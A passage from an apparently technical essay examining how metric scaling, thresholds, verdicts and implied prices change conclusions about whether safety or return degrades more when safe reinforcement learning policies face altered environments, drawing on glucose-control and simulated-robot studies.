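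| CPO | 12% | 83% | 40% | 0.73 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| CUP | 13% | 110% | 80% | 0.88 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| FOCOPS | 14% | 106% | 79% | 0.88 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| CRPO | 12% | 69% | 49% | 0.66 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 69% | 53% | 0.65 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| RCPO | 11% | 52% | 36% | 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| TRPO-Lag | 10% | 49% | 37% | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| PCPO | −5% | −3% | −2% | −0.09 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Leaving PCPO aside, for all seven algorithms the risk index worsened by a larger percentage than time in range but by a smaller percentage than time out of range, so a paper could report either result as a unanimous finding.

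When the researcher divides by the spread on the training patient, the risk index worsened more for only two of the seven algorithms, CRPO and TRPO-Lag. Most of these differences are small, and three training runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the researcher divided by the spread on the new patients instead, the risk index would have worsened more only for TRPO-Lag.

Measuring loss in spreads can penalise an algorithm for being consistent. FOCOPS's time in range fell by 12.66 points, only a fifth more than CPO's fall of 10.55. Measured in spreads, however, its loss is six times as large as CPO's, because its three training runs gave almost identical results.

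Kwon and colleagues also give limits for both measures, above 80% for time in range and below 5 for the risk index. All seven algorithms met both limits on the training patients and missed both on the new ones, so the two measures failed equally often. Checking against a limit doesn't involve adding or dividing, so the result is the same whether the researcher counts time in range above 80% or time out of range below 20%.

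The tie is partly due to the averaging. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues report results for new patients separately for the three kinds of treatment, giving 21 results for the seven algorithms. Fourteen miss both limits and five meet both, including CPO's results for type 1 diabetes and for type 2 with a pump. The other two meet the limit for time in range but miss the one for risk. This slightly favours the view that risk is the more fragile measure, though two cases out of 21 are weak evidence.

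These separate results also average higher than the main table. For CPO, the average time in range is 79.96%, compared with 76.73% in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the appendix figures wouldn't change the conclusions for any of the seven algorithms. Both percentage comparisons keep their order, the same two algorithms have the larger worsening in risk when it is divided by the spread on the training patient, and every average still misses both limits, though CPO would miss the limit for time in range by only 0.04 of a percentage point.

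PCPO would look like the most robust algorithm on every measure of change, since both of its results improved slightly. But it kept the patient it was trained on in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues call a training failure, and it missed both limits before and after the move. The other policies got worse because some of what they had learned about controlling one patient's glucose didn't work on different patients. PCPO had learned too little to get much worse. A measure of degradation can therefore make a useless policy look dependable unless the researcher also reports how well the policy worked before the move.

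### Is time in range a measure of competence?

Treating time in range as a measure of competence and the risk index as a measure of safety is an interpretation. Kwon and colleagues treat both as safety outcomes and cite the limits on both as examples of safety constraints. The interpretation rests on their finding that higher reward went with more time in range, and higher cost with a higher risk index.

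The paper's evidence for this is a pair of scatter plots of results on the training patients. The main text calls the correlation between cost and risk positive. The appendix calls it negative, probably by mistake, since it also says that lower cost went with lower risk. More importantly, the paper gives no raw return or cost for the new patients, so readers can't tell whether the policies exceeded their training cost limit of 100 after the move. The limits of 80% and 5 apply to different quantities.

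Reward and cost are also unusually closely related in this simulator, because both use the same risk function. At each step, the simulator forecasts glucose over the next two hours twice, once with the policy's recommendation and once with no action. The reward is mainly the difference in risk between the two forecasts, with smaller terms that discourage unnecessary doses and meals. The cost comes from the same risk function, multiplied by 0.35. An agent therefore earns reward largely by making the patient safer. If a new patient's glucose would run much higher without treatment, the policy has more risk to remove, so its return could conceivably rise even while time in range falls.

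The two clinical measures also overlap, because both come from the same glucose readings, and Kwon and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between them. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether competence or safety is more fragile in general, but better evidence about scaling. If the order of two such closely related measures can reverse when a researcher counts hours out of range instead of hours in range, a comparison between a robot's speed and its collisions is probably at least as vulnerable to the same problem.

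### The choice can carry a value judgement

Researchers who study health inequality have argued for years about absolute and relative changes. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, use deaths from prostate cancer among black and white men in the United States as an example. Between 1990 and 2005, the death rate fell by 30.8% for black men and 36.4% for white men. The ratio between the rates therefore rose from 2.18 to 2.38, which Harper and colleagues count as an increase in inequality of about 16%. But the death rate for black men started much higher and fell by more in absolute terms, by 24 deaths per 100,000 against 13, so the difference between the rates shrank by 26%.

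They give a second example in which both groups' health got worse, which is closer to what happens to a policy in a new environment. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among American men with little education and from 8.6% to 17.1% among those with more. The less educated group had the smaller relative increase (75% against 99%) but the larger absolute one (10.3 points against 8.5), so relative inequality fell while absolute inequality rose.

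Harper and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures is partly a moral decision. Someone who looks only at the ratio treats equality as important in itself, regardless of the number of deaths. They don't recommend one measure for every purpose, but ask researchers to state which judgement their choice involves. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, warn that it is easy to present whichever measure best supports a chosen conclusion. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews usually recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, though many studies still report only relative ones.

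Health researchers compare the same outcome in two groups of people, whereas a safety researcher compares two different outcomes for one policy, so the comparison with reinforcement learning is not exact. But the choice of scale raises a similar question about what matters. With a new patient, one glucose controller's time out of range might rise from 2% to 4%, and another's from 40% to 60%. The relative rise is 100% for the first controller and 50% for the second, but the first patient spends about half an hour more out of range each day, and the second nearly five hours more.

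A doctor concerned with harm to patients would probably look at the absolute change in hours. An engineer who had promised that the controller would fail no more than 2% of the time might reasonably care that failures had doubled. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which controller had degraded more, because they need the number for different purposes.

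## How does the choice of threshold change the answer?

In the running example, cost rises from 20 to 30 unsafe steps whatever the threshold is. But most published safety scores depend on the threshold, so a researcher can make the rise look large or small, or make it disappear, by choosing a different threshold for the same episodes.

### Four scores for the same costs

Papers score a cost C against a threshold d in four main ways. Normalised cost is C / d, which is the DSRL score. Overshoot is max(0, C − d), which is the numerator of Safety Gym's normalised violation. The verdict is "safe" if C is within d. The safe share is the percentage of policies, or of test environments, with a "safe" verdict.

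Calculating the safe share requires several results, so suppose the researcher runs the frozen policy in ten altered environments and finds costs of 12, 14, 16, 18, 19, 21, 30, 39, 55 and 76. The average is still 30. The table shows scores for the move from a cost of 20 to an average of 30 at six thresholds.

| Threshold d | Normalised cost | Rise in normalised cost | Overshoot | Verdict | Safe share after the move |
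|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 → 3.00 | 1.00 | 10 → 20 | unsafe → unsafe | 0% |
| 20 | 1.00 → 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 → 10 | safe → unsafe | 50% |
| 25 | 0.80 → 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 → 5 | safe → unsafe | 60% |
| 40 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 → 0 | safe → safe | 80% |
| 50 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 → 0 | safe → safe | 80% |
| 80 | 0.25 → 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 → 0 | safe → safe | 100% |

Return falls by 200 points, which is 0.2 of the recorded range from 0 to 1,000. Normalised cost rises by 10/d, where d is the threshold. This rise is more than 0.2 when d is below 50 and less than 0.2 when d is above 50. Safety therefore degrades more than competence at the original threshold of 20, but at a threshold of 80, competence degrades 1.6 times as much as safety.

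With overshoot, the conclusion reverses at a different threshold. To compare overshoot with the loss of return, the researcher has to divide it by something, and the threshold d is the obvious choice. For thresholds from 20 to 30, the rise in overshoot, divided by d, is (30 − d)/d, which equals 0.2 when d is 25. For any threshold between 25 and 50, normalised cost therefore shows safety degrading more, while overshoot shows competence degrading more.

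The verdict changes only for thresholds from 20 up to just below 30. The safe share changes more gradually because each environment crosses the limit at its own point.

### Averaging over several thresholds

Scores on the DSRL benchmark are usually averages over three thresholds. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives these as 20, 40 and 80 for the benchmark's Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for its other two groups of tasks.

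Averaging over several thresholds doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of thresholds. If a policy's cost C is the same at every threshold, the average of C/20, C/40 and C/80 is about C/34, where 34 is the harmonic mean of the three thresholds. In the running example, this average rises by 0.29, so safety appears to degrade more than competence, although the reverse is true at a threshold of 80. With thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, the harmonic mean is about 17 and the average rises by 0.58.

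The same arithmetic can recover a raw cost from a published average. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, uses the same policy for all three thresholds. On a task where a simple robot must reach a goal, the policy's average normalised cost is 0.95, which corresponds to a raw cost of about 33, well above the tightest threshold.

These calculations hold the policy fixed, but most methods in the benchmark change their behaviour with the threshold. Some train a separate policy for each threshold, while others, such as the Constrained Decision Transformer, train one model that takes the threshold as an input. A policy meant for a threshold of 80 will probably have a higher cost before the move than one meant for 20.

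This could remove the reversal. If a new environment raises every policy's cost by half, a policy with a cost of 20 goes to 30 and one with a cost of 80 goes to 120, so normalised cost rises by 0.5 in both cases. If the new environment instead adds ten unsafe steps to each policy's total, normalised cost rises by 0.5 and 0.125, as in the fixed-policy calculation. Only an experiment can show which case better describes a given task.

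### Average cost against the safe share

In two cases from an earlier study, average cost and the safe share give opposite rankings. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on five simulated control tasks: one with a pole on a sliding cart, two with a two-legged walker and two with a four-legged robot. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the threshold is 100 unsafe steps. They then changed the length of the pole or the walker's torso, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso, and ran the policies in the altered simulators.

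The RAMU method prepares a policy for such changes using data from a single environment. For each recorded movement from one state to the next, it generates five altered versions by stretching or shrinking the movement by up to 20% in each dimension. It then estimates the future reward and cost that would follow from each version. A risk-neutral form averages the five estimates, while a risk-averse form gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

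Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU with a standard algorithm and with domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator. One form of domain randomisation varied the same property as the tests, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different property from the tests, such as the pole's mass instead of its length. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second policy occasionally takes over with actions meant to cause unsafe steps.

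| Method | Safe share | Average cost relative to the standard algorithm | Average return relative to the standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| RAMU, risk-neutral | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

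Domain randomisation has a larger safe share than risk-neutral RAMU (76% against 74%) but also a higher average cost (0.72 against 0.67). Compared with standard training, randomising the wrong property raises the safe share from 51% to 55% but also raises the average cost from 1.00 to 1.02. Queeney and Benosman don't discuss either reversal in ranking, though they conclude that randomising the wrong property provides little benefit.

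A few very bad results can produce this pattern. Suppose one method has a cost of 90 in eight environments and 400 in the other two, while a second has a cost of 110 in all ten. With a threshold of 100, the first method has a safe share of 80% and an average cost of 152, while the second has a safe share of 0% and an average cost of 110.

Another possible explanation is how the study scales cost. It divides each cost by the standard algorithm's average cost on the same task in the same environment, not by the threshold. If the standard algorithm's average cost is 10 and another method's cost is 30, the other method scores 3.0, although both costs are far below a threshold of 100. The summary figures don't show which explanation applies.

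These reversals concern which method is safer in changed environments. They don't show whether cost worsens more than return, because each figure compares two methods after the change. A policy could have a relative cost of 0.51 and still be much less safe than it was in its original environment.

The reversals are also small. The six methods form 15 pairs, and the two safety measures rank 13 of them the same way. The summary gives no margins of error, and each method had only five training runs per task, so chance could explain both disagreements. The larger result, that risk-averse RAMU and adversarial training were the safest, holds on both measures.

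### One threshold for every task

A researcher might try to avoid choosing separate thresholds by using the same one for every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tested this on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The main experiment used a threshold of 5 for three running tasks with a speed limit, 20 for reaching a goal (Goal), 35 for pushing a box to a target (Push) and 40 for pressing the right button among moving obstacles (Button). A repeat of the experiment used 20 for every task.

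The paper compares four methods. PPO-Lag learns from the true cost. The other three, including its own method, PbCRL, infer what is unsafe from simulated human judgements about recorded behaviour. The table gives the returns on the two tasks where the uniform threshold was tighter.

| Method | Push, d = 35 | Push, d = 20 | Button, d = 40 | Button, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
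| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |

Li and colleagues report that returns fell close to zero for every method, making the methods impossible to tell apart. This slightly overstates the drop, since PPO-Lag kept 38% of its earlier return on Push and 29% on Button. Three of the methods were roughly indistinguishable by return, but costs still differed, ranging on Push from 14.42 for RLSF to 28.21 for PPO-BT.

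On the running tasks, the uniform threshold allowed four times as much cost as before. PPO-Lag used nearly all of the new allowance, but its returns rose by only 7%, 1% and 6%. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit can be too loose to matter on easy tasks and too strict for a policy to succeed on hard ones.

The experiment involved no change of environment, but it shows that the threshold affects how much return a policy has to lose. If a new environment reduced return by three points, a Push policy that starts at 4.77 would still have a positive return, but one that starts at 1.81 would not. A tight threshold therefore makes safety look more fragile, both because it magnifies any rise in normalised cost and because it can leave the policy with little return to lose.

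Queeney and Benosman avoided much of this problem by adjusting what counts as an unsafe step. They kept the threshold at 100 but varied a coefficient that sets, for example, how fast a joint may move before the step counts as unsafe. For each task, they tested four settings and chose the strictest one at which the standard safe algorithm still earned as much return as an algorithm that ignored cost. If no setting achieved this, they chose the one that came closest. This leaves more return to lose, but a limit of 100 unsafe steps is then not equally strict across tasks.

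The results from Li and colleagues also show that normalised cost can stay almost the same across two thresholds while overshoot grows. On the task with a two-legged cheetah, PPO-BT had a cost of 5.58 against a threshold of 5 and a cost of 22.50 against a threshold of 20. The normalised costs are 1.12 and 1.13, but the overshoots are 0.58 and 2.50. Someone who pays for each unsafe step, perhaps in repairs, would care about the overshoot.

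### Verdicts close to the limit

A verdict of safe or unsafe avoids the choice between ratios and differences, but it doesn't distinguish a cost just above the threshold from one far above it. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, PPO-Lag's average cost on a humanoid running task was 5.03 ± 1.93 against a threshold of 5. Under a strict threshold, this result is unsafe, as are those on Goal (20.70 against 20) and Push (36.17 against 35). Li and colleagues nevertheless describe PPO-Lag as satisfying the true constraints, presumably because the excess is small.

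If the cost limit is applied strictly, PPO-Lag is safe on three of the six tasks and PbCRL is safe on all six. With the uniform threshold of 20, each is safe on four, so PbCRL no longer has an advantage. Most of the costs that determine these counts are within about 5% of the limit.

Repeating an experiment can also change whether a policy counts as safe. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Su and colleagues both report results for the Constrained Decision Transformer on the same benchmark. The table gives the transformer's average normalised cost on four tasks with a simple robot, where a cost below 1 counts as safe.

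| Task | Cost in *Conditional Sequence Modeling* | Cost in Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| PointPush1 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| PointPush2 | 1.69 | 0.65 |

The verdict differs between the two sets of results on all four tasks, even though the environment was the same and normalised return differs by no more than 0.07. The cause may be differences in training or implementation. If a policy's verdict flips after a move, the researcher therefore needs to know how often it would have flipped without the move. One way to estimate this is to retrain the policy several times and test it in the original environment.

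### Slack below the threshold

A policy's slack is how far its cost is below the threshold. Overshoot, verdicts and Safety Gym's normalised violation don't change until the slack is gone. With a threshold of 40, the policy in the running example starts with 20 steps of slack and finishes with 10, so a study that reported only return and verdicts would show a clear loss of competence and no loss of safety.

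Su and colleagues give a formula for how much protection slack provides. Under strong assumptions, the probability that an episode stays within the limit is at least

1 − exp(−m² / (2H c_max²)).

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, c_max is the maximum cost per step, and m is the margin left after allowing for errors in the policy's implicit predictions of cost. Since cost can't be negative, m can't exceed the threshold. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a margin of 20 guarantees at least an 18% chance of staying within the limit, and a margin of 80 guarantees at least 96%. The true chances may be much higher.

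Prediction errors add up over an episode, so an average error of 0.01 per step uses up 10 steps of margin in 1,000 steps and reduces the guarantees to 5% and 91%. Su and colleagues warn that their assumption about the size of these errors can fail in very unfamiliar states. A changed environment may well produce such states, so a policy can stay within a loose threshold even when its predictions have become worse.

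Slack can also reduce return. Queeney and Benosman varied the size of the alterations that RAMU uses in training. Larger alterations produced policies that met the limit more reliably in changed environments but earned less return. Li and colleagues trained PPO-BT on the Goal task with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of the true limit of 20. The stricter limits reduced its cost, but its balance between return and cost was worse than PbCRL's.

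A before-and-after comparison leaves out any return that a policy gave up during training. Suppose a cautious version of the policy in the running example starts with a return of 650 and a cost of 5, then moves to 600 and 15. Its return falls by 50, and its cost stays below a threshold of 20. By either measure it looks more robust than the original policy, whose return fell from 800 to 600. But both policies end with a return of 600, and the cautious one earned 150 less in the original environment.

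### A matching minimum for return

Competence can fail a verdict only if the researcher also sets a minimum acceptable return, L. The running example then has four possible outcomes.

| Minimum return | d = 25 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 500 | Only safety fails | Neither fails |
| L = 700 | Both fail | Only competence fails |

Paired verdicts need no exchange rate between reward and cost, but the outcome still depends on both limits. The diabetes study had clinical limits for both measures, but simulated robot tasks rarely have outside standards. One option is to set the reward limit L at the return of the simpler controller that the new policy is meant to replace, because there would be no reason to use the new policy if its return were lower.

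The two limits also allow a more detailed comparison, in which the researcher divides each change by the slack available before the move:

cost: (C1 − C0) / (d − C0)

return: (R0 − R1) / (R0 − L).

A value above 1 means the change broke the limit. With d at 25 and L at 700, both values are 2, because cost rose by 10 with 5 steps of slack and return fell by 200 with 100 points of slack. Raising d to 40 lowers the cost value to 0.5 and leaves the return value at 2. If both changes grow steadily as the environment moves further from the original, the quantity with the larger value breaks its limit first.

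These ratios stay the same if the designer changes the unit of reward or adds a constant to it, provided L changes in the same way. They fail when a policy starts exactly at its limit, because the slack is then zero. The policy in the running example starts at its limit under the original threshold of 20, as an ideal learner often would. The researcher must then either report that the policy had no room for a rise in cost or test it against a looser limit than the one used in training.

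The choice of L is also open to abuse, because a researcher who has seen the results can always pick a minimum return that makes the policy pass or fail on competence. Setting both limits before the test would prevent this.

### Equal totals, different severity

All four scores use the total cost of an episode, or an average of such totals, so they ignore the order of unsafe steps. Suppose one episode has 30 unsafe steps scattered through it and another has 30 in a row. With a threshold of 20, both have a normalised cost of 1.5, an overshoot of 10 and a verdict of "unsafe". If an unsafe step means that a motor is running too hot, the unbroken run is probably much more harmful, because the motor has no time to cool.

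A metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) captures this difference. It is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over many episodes. The EMCC would be 1 if every episode followed the scattered pattern and 30 if every episode followed the unbroken one.

EMCC can also fall when total cost rises. If the 20 unsafe steps before the move formed one run and the 30 afterwards were all isolated, total cost would rise by 50% while EMCC fell from 20 to 1. If the total stayed at 20 but isolated steps became a single run, EMCC would rise from 1 to 20, while the four threshold scores would stay the same at any threshold.

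Long runs are plausible in practice. Li and colleagues argue that one violation often leads to others, since a robot that has hit an obstacle is still near hazards. They describe the resulting costs as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few episodes are far worse than the rest. For example, nine episodes with 10 unsafe steps each and one with 210 have an average cost of 30, the same as ten episodes with 30 each. With a threshold of 20, a policy judged by its average cost is unsafe in both cases, although nine of the ten episodes in the first case were within the limit.

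EMCC misses other kinds of harm. A robot that alternates between safe and unsafe steps throughout an episode has 500 unsafe steps but an EMCC of 1. Researchers would therefore need to report EMCC alongside total cost. EMCC and return also have different units, so comparing a longer run of violations with a lower return still requires choosing a scale.

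## Can a price convert cost into reward?

A price sets how many points of reward cancel one unit of cost, whereas a threshold only separates acceptable cost from unacceptable cost. Mankowitz and colleagues used a price to score policies in altered environments. To their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how changes in the environment affect a policy's ability to meet its constraint.

### The penalised return

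Their score is

penalised return = R − 1,000 × max(0, c − d),

where c is the average cost per step and d is the threshold on the same scale. If a policy has a return of 800 and is unsafe on 15% of steps, against a threshold of 10%, its penalised return is 800 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 750.

The main comparison covers six tasks. Each combines a simulated robot, one constraint and one physical property that the researchers alter. As in the running example, episodes last 1,000 steps and the highest possible return is 1,000.

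| Robot and constraint | Threshold | Altered property | Original value | Values used in training | Range of held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, limit on the pole's speed near balance | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Same | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Same | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
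| Four-legged robot, limit on joint angles | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Two-legged walker, limit on joint speed | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Same | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Some tests are severe. The longest held-out shin is nearly five times its original length, and every held-out torso is longer than any in training.

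During training the agent acts only in the nominal environment, but after each action the simulator also calculates where that action would have led with each of the altered values used in training. A robust method then plans for the worst of these outcomes, which may be the lowest future return, the highest future cost, or both. Mankowitz and colleagues added these methods to two standard algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and trained each version five times. The table gives averages over all the held-out environments.

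| Method | Plans for the worst in | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-D4PG | Neither | 673.21 | 0.182 | 491.45 |
| R-D4PG | Return | 707.79 | 0.166 | 542.02 |
| RC-D4PG | Cost | 684.30 | 0.106 | 578.60 |
| SR3C-D4PG | Cost (and averages return) | 723.11 | 0.122 | 601.02 |
| R3C-D4PG | Both | 734.45 | 0.099 | 635.25 |
| C-DMPO | Neither | 598.75 | 0.187 | 411.38 |
| R-DMPO | Return | 686.13 | 0.187 | 499.58 |
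| RC-DMPO | Cost | 673.98 | 0.118 | 555.81 |
| R3C-DMPO | Both | 752.47 | 0.100 | 652.97 |

(The paper rounds overshoot to two decimals. The third comes from the difference between return and penalised return.)

### Why 1,000?

The penalised return and its price of 1,000 come from Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. They chose this price because 1,000 is the highest possible return, and they say the penalised return gives essentially equal weight to performance and the constraint.

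This reasoning requires the cost of a step to be at most 1. That is true here. The tasks come from a suite that *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes, in which every constraint is binary, and each task uses only one constraint. Average cost therefore runs from 0 to 1 while return runs from 0 to 1,000. Dividing the whole score by 1,000 gives

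R / 1,000 − max(0, c − d),

which is return as a fraction of its maximum, minus the fraction of steps that were unsafe beyond the allowance. The price of 1,000 is thus a range normalisation, like dividing return by its recorded range in DSRL, except that here cost is divided by its range too. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, it amounts to one point of reward per unsafe step.

The two ranges don't match exactly, because overshoot can't exceed 1 − d. The largest possible penalty is 885 points in the cart tasks and 900 in the walker tasks, but only 300 for the four-legged robot, whose threshold allows it to be unsafe on 70% of steps. If that robot earned the maximum return while breaking its joint limit on every step, it would score 700 and rank above a robot that earned 690 without ever breaking the limit.

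The same price would have a different meaning on a benchmark with a different kind of cost. In some of the CRAX tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, for example, the cost grows as a robot moves deeper into a hazard. A single step can then cost more than 1, so a price equal to the maximum return no longer makes the two ranges equal.

### The price at which a ranking reverses

Suppose method A has the higher return and method B has the lower overshoot. They have equal penalised returns when the price is

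(R_A − R_B) / (overshoot_A − overshoot_B).

A ranks higher than B only below this break-even price. R-D4PG earns 23.49 points more than RC-D4PG but has 0.060 more overshoot, so the break-even price is about 390. RC-D4PG is better at the published price of 1,000, but R-D4PG would be better at 300. The break-even price for the DMPO versions of the same two methods is about 180.

These break-even prices are rough because the margins on the two D4PG returns, ±65 and ±84, are several times the difference between the returns. Another set of training runs could easily put RC-D4PG ahead on return as well, which would make it the better policy at any price.

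The only other pair whose order depends on the price is SR3C-D4PG and RC-D4PG, which swap ranks at a price of about 2,370. R3C has both the highest return and the lowest overshoot with each base algorithm, so the study's main conclusion, that R3C performs best, holds whatever price is chosen.

Break-even prices also help interpret the earlier results of Calian and colleagues, who trained agents on four tasks without changing the environment afterwards. They varied how strict the constraints were, and some of the resulting tasks could not be solved without a violation. Some agents trained with a fixed price per unsafe step, while others adjusted the price as they learned. MetaL, one of the agents that adjusted the price, also learned how fast to adjust it.

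| Agent | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cost | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
| Adjusts the price to meet the constraint | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed price of 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| Fixed price of 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
| Fixed price of 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

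At any price below about 860, the agent that ignores cost outranks the one that tries to meet the constraint. The chosen price is not far above that, so a slightly lower one would have reversed their order. MetaL's lead depends much less on the choice of price, since it ranks first at every price from about 26 to about 3,350.

With fixed prices, too, a higher price on cost didn't always produce a safer policy. When the price rose from 1 to 100, return fell by more than half, but overshoot rose slightly. A training price of 1 per unsafe step corresponds to the evaluation price of 1,000, but the agent trained at 0.1 scored higher than the one trained at 1. One reason may be that training penalized every unsafe step, while the evaluation penalized only those above the threshold.

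None of these rankings measures degradation, which would require each policy's results from before the move as well as after it.

### Pricing the loss in the running example

In the running example, return falls by 200 points and cost rises by 10 unsafe steps, so the two losses are equal at a price of 20 points per unsafe step. Safety degraded more than competence if the price is higher than that, and less if it is lower. The policy starts at its cost threshold of 20 unsafe steps, so all 10 extra steps exceed the threshold.

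This is the same 20 that appeared earlier as the critical value of s_R/s_C, the ratio of the return scale to the cost scale. That ratio is a price, in points of reward per unit of cost, so every scaling method implies a price, even when its designers never mention one.

| Method of scaling | Implied price of an unsafe step | Rise in cost, in points of reward | Cost's share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
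| Largest possible values, as in the penalised return | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| Safety Gym formulas | 9 | 90 | 31% |
| Break-even | 20 | 200 | 50% |
| Percentage changes | 40 | 400 | 67% |
| DSRL formulas | 50 | 500 | 71% |

The robot can earn at most one point per step, so at a price of 1, an unsafe step cancels one step of perfect performance. At a price of 50, it cancels fifty. A designer who knows what the robot does may be able to judge which price is closer to the truth. It is harder to make that judgement about a pair of normalisation formulas.

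Pricing also avoids the problem of choosing a zero point for reward. If the designer adds a constant to every step's reward, the loss is still 200 points and the break-even price is still 20. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the price must also rise tenfold because the units of reward have changed.

The penalised return alone doesn't show whether the policy lost more in reward or in safety. In the running example, at a price of 1, it falls by 210 points, from 800 to 590. It would fall by the same amount if the policy lost 110 points of return and had 100 more unsafe steps. Anyone comparing safety with competence needs to see the change in return and the change in unsafe steps separately.

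### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Training often produces a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The method described at the start maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and adjusts λ as it trains. At the solution, λ is the extra return per unit of cost gained by slightly loosening the threshold d.

To see why, let V(d) be the best return possible with a threshold of d. If λ has settled at its correct value, no policy can do better than the optimal one once cost carries that price. The optimal policy also either has a cost of exactly d or a multiplier of zero. For every policy, then,

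R − λC ≤ V(d) − λd.

If the threshold rises to d + ε, any policy that obeys it has C ≤ d + ε, so its return is at most V(d) + λε. Loosening the threshold by ε therefore raises the best return by at most λε. By the same argument, tightening it by ε lowers the best return by at least λε. If V is smooth at d, these two bounds imply that its slope there is λ.

In the running example, suppose the best policies available are the cautious one from earlier (return 650, cost 5), the original (return 800, cost 20), an agent that ignores cost (return 900, cost 120), and random mixtures of these. When the cost threshold is between 5 and 20, allowing one more unsafe step adds 10 points of return, so λ is 10. Between 20 and 120, λ is 1, and above 120 it is 0 because the constraint no longer restricts anything. At a threshold of exactly 20, where the slope changes, any λ from 1 to 10 is correct.

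This price is attractive because it follows from the designer's own threshold. A designer who knows these options and insists on a limit of 15 rather than 16 gives up 10 points of return to avoid one unsafe step. At prices from 1 to 10 points per unsafe step, the ten extra unsafe steps are worth 10 to 100 points, so competence degraded more than safety.

However, λ is valid only near the threshold, and a small change in the limit can alter it tenfold, as it does here at a limit of 20. It also describes the nominal environment, and the trade-off between return and cost may be quite different after the move.

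Recalculating λ for the frozen policy in the new environment doesn't help. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with average cost C and threshold d, λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − C), which is linear in λ. If the cost is below the threshold, the minimum is at λ = 0. If the cost is 30 and the threshold is 20, the expression is −10λ, which keeps falling as λ grows, so λ is set to whatever maximum the researcher has allowed.

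A more serious problem is that the multiplier can fall to zero when a policy meets its constraint by a comfortable margin. Mankowitz and colleagues tracked the multiplier λ for their DMPO methods on the walker with altered thighs. It quickly fell to zero for C-DMPO and R-DMPO, which both satisfied the constraint in the nominal environment but complied poorly in a held-out one. A researcher who priced those violations at the multiplier from training would have given them a penalty of zero.

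The multiplier λ did not settle at zero for RC-DMPO or R3C-DMPO, even though both methods also met the constraint in the nominal environment. Both methods updated λ using the worst estimated cost across the altered versions of the environment, so λ kept responding to violations that the agent never experienced. λ was also noisier, and the policies' costs stayed so far below the threshold that Mankowitz and colleagues suspect the policies may be overly conservative.

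The value of λ at the end of a real training run may also depend heavily on the algorithm's settings. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that two common methods, PPOLag and RCPO, are sensitive to the learning rate for λ and often train unstably. In one of the impossible tasks of Calian and colleagues, MetaL's multiplier settled on a value only because its learning rate had shrunk almost to zero.

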